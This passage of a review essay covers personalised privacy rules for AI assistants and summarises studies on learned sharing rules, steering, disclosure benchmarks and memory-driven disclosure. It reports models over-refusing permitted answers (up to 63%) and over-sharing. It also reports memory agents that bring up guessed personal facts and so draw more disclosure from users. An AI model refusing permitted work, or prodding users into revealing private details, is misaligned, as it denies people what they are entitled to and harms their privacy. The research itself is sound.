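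Half of the 20 ARIEL errors that the researchers examined came from badly built ladders, often because a recipient such as a housemate appeared only once or twice in the user's history. A quarter came from users contradicting themselves. A single ladder can also misrepresent a user's preferences. An employee might tell a stranger what she earns but not a coworker who could resent it. If her ladder ranks coworkers as more trusted than strangers, her willingness to tell the stranger would wrongly imply that she would tell the coworker too.

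### Rules in the user's own words

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, had 307 smartphone users in the United States and the United Kingdom write their own rules by answering four questions about their attitudes to sharing. Participants then made 14,682 decisions about whether to let well-known apps use resources such as their contacts or microphone. The researchers compared these decisions with those a language model made with and without the participants' answers, which it received as a "privacy statement".

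Users' written statements raised GPT-4o's agreement with them from 66.5% to 70.4%, and Mistral Medium 3's from 67.4% to 69.9%. The change in agreement varied widely between people, from a gain of 55 percentage points to a loss of 33. Those who gained most tended to have simple, strong views, such as "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs", and acted on them. Some of those who lost most had written equally strong statements but then made decisions that contradicted them.

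The statements also reduced how often GPT-4o wrongly allowed access, from 16.4% of cases to 10.4%, but increased how often it wrongly denied access, from 17.2% to 19.2%. If wrongly allowing access is nine times as harmful as wrongly denying it, total harm falls by almost a third. In CIDER, by contrast, past choices could make GPT-5.4 more harmful by making it too permissive.

Groschupp and colleagues also report a setting in which the personalised GPT-4o decides 64% of requests on its own and never allows something the user would deny. In this setting, it allows a request only when it is completely confident. The other figures imply that about 64% of its decisions were already denials before this requirement, so it apparently still refuses those requests and asks the user about nearly everything else. Of the decisions it makes alone, 30% deny something the user would have allowed. An assistant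 like this would never leak a salary by mistake, but it would have to check with the user before answering the colleague.

### Whether models obey

A clear rule is useful only if the assistant follows it. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* tested whether small models do. For each of its four disclosure profiles, the prompt listed the allowed and denied items and told the model to give that list the highest priority. The table averages the results over the profiles. Over-sharing is how often the model answered when it should have refused, and over-refusal is how often it didn't answer when it should have.

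| Model | Over-sharing, prompt only | Over-refusal, prompt only | Over-sharing, with steering | Over-refusal, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 57% | 7% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 63% | 4% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38% | 16% | 9% | 9% |

The researchers also report that, in cases where the policy should have turned an answer into a refusal, Gemma ignored the policy 74% of the time and the larger Qwen model 51% of the time. But this measure counts a model as ignoring the policy whenever its response stayed the same with and without it, even if the model refused both times, as the user wanted. The larger Qwen model rarely over-shared, so much of its 51% probably consists of correct refusals.

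The steering method, REPAIR, trains a simple classifier on each attention head to detect whether the model should answer, refuse because of the user's policy, or refuse because the task doesn't need the information. For each new request, it then takes a majority vote of the predictions from the most accurate heads. If the result is to refuse, REPAIR replaces those heads' activity with the average from correct refusals. If the result is to answer, it pushes their activity away from refusal. This requires access to the model's internals. For a fixed list of fields, a developer could get stronger protection by deleting the denied fields before passing the data to the model.

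Deletion is harder when the user permits a vague version of a fact. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma, 2026) tested this with 16,105 tasks about invented people. In one, a profile gives San Francisco as someone's birthplace and the rule allows only the country, so mentioning California breaks it. Eleven models broke such rules in 10% of cases when GPT-4o judged the outputs and 14% when Claude Sonnet 5 did. In 62% of the violations GPT-4o found, the model revealed more than the rule allowed but not the exact fact. Searching the output for the private value missed more than four-fifths of all violations.

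How often models broke a rule depended on what the rule allowed and, even more, on the task. When a rule let models disclose a place to some level of detail, they broke it less than 1% of the time. For specific occupations, they broke it 16% of the time if the rule allowed a cluster of similar roles and 36% if it allowed only the broad sector. When models had to keep an occupation entirely secret, violations ranged from 0.2% for recommending productivity habits to 69% for describing the person's professional background. Few outputs mentioned that such a request conflicted with the rule.

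PDC-Bench doesn't cover income, but the same error is easy to make with a salary range. Suppose the user allows her assistant to say that she earns between 55,000 and 70,000. If it adds that she earned 57,000 before a recent raise of 5,000, the colleague can work out that she now earns 62,000, even though that figure isn't in the reply.

### What asking costs the user

Following users' rules doesn't help if they can't say in advance what they want. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences a language model had drawn from their own conversations. The users reacted with more curiosity than distress, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider using them. To write suitable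 rules beforehand, they would have needed to anticipate both what would be inferred and who would receive it.

A user's rules needn't be final. The assistant can show her what it has shared and let her amend them. This works for disclosures that happen repeatedly, but it can't undo the first one, so the assistant should ask before it tells a new kind of recipient anything sensitive.

People who face too many privacy questions stop thinking about their answers. An assistant that received 20 requests a day and referred the same share of them to its user as ARIEL did would interrupt her between 5 and 9 times a day. It could interrupt her less by asking only when the expected harm of deciding without her is greater than the harm of the interruption. Suppose wrongly withholding information does 1 unit of harm, a question does 0.2, and p is the probability that she wants to share. If wrongly sharing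 also does 1 unit of harm, asking is worthwhile when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If wrongly sharing does 9 units, asking is worthwhile when p is between 0.2 and about 0.98, so questions are hardest to avoid for the disclosures that people care most about.

A rule can itself reveal private information. "Never mention my diagnosis to my employer" reveals that the user has a diagnosis, and *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* warns that attackers can trick an agent into revealing what it has stored. A user can instead write a rule about health in general, or keep the rule on her own device. The second option is currently less accurate. With Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run locally, ARIEL's error rate on the smart-home survey was about 16%, twice its rate with GPT-5.

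Recommendations can also influence users' answers. Groschupp and colleagues showed participants 611 cases in which GPT-4o had disagreed with them about whether to allow access, along with its reasons. Participants sided with the model in 49% of these cases, but the study doesn't show whether its reasons were good or merely persuasive. They accepted its decision 60% of the time when they had allowed access and it had denied it, but only 27% of the time in the reverse case, so they weren't simply deferring to it. A developer who wants to learn people's own preferences should record their decisions before showing them a recommendation, as Groschupp and colleagues did.

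### How memory leads to more disclosure

An assistant can influence what its user discloses even without asking about privacy. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes taken from US census data, who talked to a support agent over 80 sessions. Only some agents could consult a memory of earlier sessions. At the start of a session, users revealed exact attributes about equally often to agents with and without a memory. After the agent had replied, they did so in 18.5% of messages if it had a memory and 12.1% if it didn't.

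The increase came from the agent bringing up what it already knew or suspected. Suppose a user mentions a pay rise, and in a later session her assistant offers a budget "for someone on about 60,000". If she replies that she earns 62,000, the assistant saves the exact figure to its memory. If she says nothing, it may save its guess. Kaneko and colleagues found that removing such mentions reduced later disclosure about twice as much as would be expected from the mentions' effects on single replies.

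Refusing to discuss the subject was also risky, because the model's guesses then shifted towards sensitive answers, such as having no health insurance or being in one of the two lowest income bands. A guess about income may be wrong, since people who feel well paid may refuse too, but the user can't correct it without revealing what she earns.

A language model simulated the users, although a pilot with eight people had results in the same direction. When the researchers told the agent not to state or presuppose personal attributes, the amount that could be inferred from its records fell to about the level without memory, and most of the improvement in its answers remained. This also matters for systems that learn rules from behaviour, because a user who doesn't correct her assistant's guess about her hasn't agreed to let it share that guess with others.

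### When the information is someone else's

Ana is happy for colleagues to know her salary, so she tells her assistant to answer questions about pay. Bo, who does the same job, keeps his salary private but has told Ana what it is in a confidential email. A colleague now asks Ana's assistant what people in that job earn. Taken literally, Ana's rule allows the assistant to reveal both salaries.

The sender, recipient and type of information are the same in both cases, but the subject changes from Ana to Bo, and the transmission principle is now confidence. Ana's preference can't settle whether to share Bo's salary, because Bo would bear the harm. The assistant might be 95% sure that Ana wants to answer but think there is only a 10% chance that Bo would agree. It should compare the second probability with the threshold for sharing, and that threshold should reflect how much disclosure would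 harm Bo.

None of the systems above would handle this well without changes. ARIEL assumes that every request is about the user. If a developer added other people as possible subjects, a request for Bo's salary could differ from an approved request for Ana's in only one parameter. ARIEL would then treat Ana's approval as a precedent for sharing Bo's salary. Phone permissions have the same flaw, because an address book consists mostly of other people's details. In the first study by Liu and colleagues, every participant's settings let apps use the participant's contacts for social networking without anyone asking those contacts.

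A better design would check whose information it is before applying the user's rule. Ana's rule would decide whether the assistant can disclose her own salary, subject to the law. To disclose Bo's, the assistant would need both Ana's permission and a norm that allows the disclosure, or Bo's consent. Ana could make the assistant more protective of Bo than the norm requires, but not less. A pooled reward could help estimate that norm, since its lack of information about Ana is an advantage here. The norm would still need exceptions, for instance when the law requires Ana to disclose what Bo told her.

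Some cases are still difficult. If only Ana and Bo do this job and the colleague already knows their average salary, Ana's salary reveals Bo's. Forbidding the assistant to state Ana's salary would let Bo veto what she says about her own pay, a restriction many countries would be reluctant to impose. The assistant can avoid supplying the average, and before stating Ana's salary, it can warn her that doing so will reveal Bo's.
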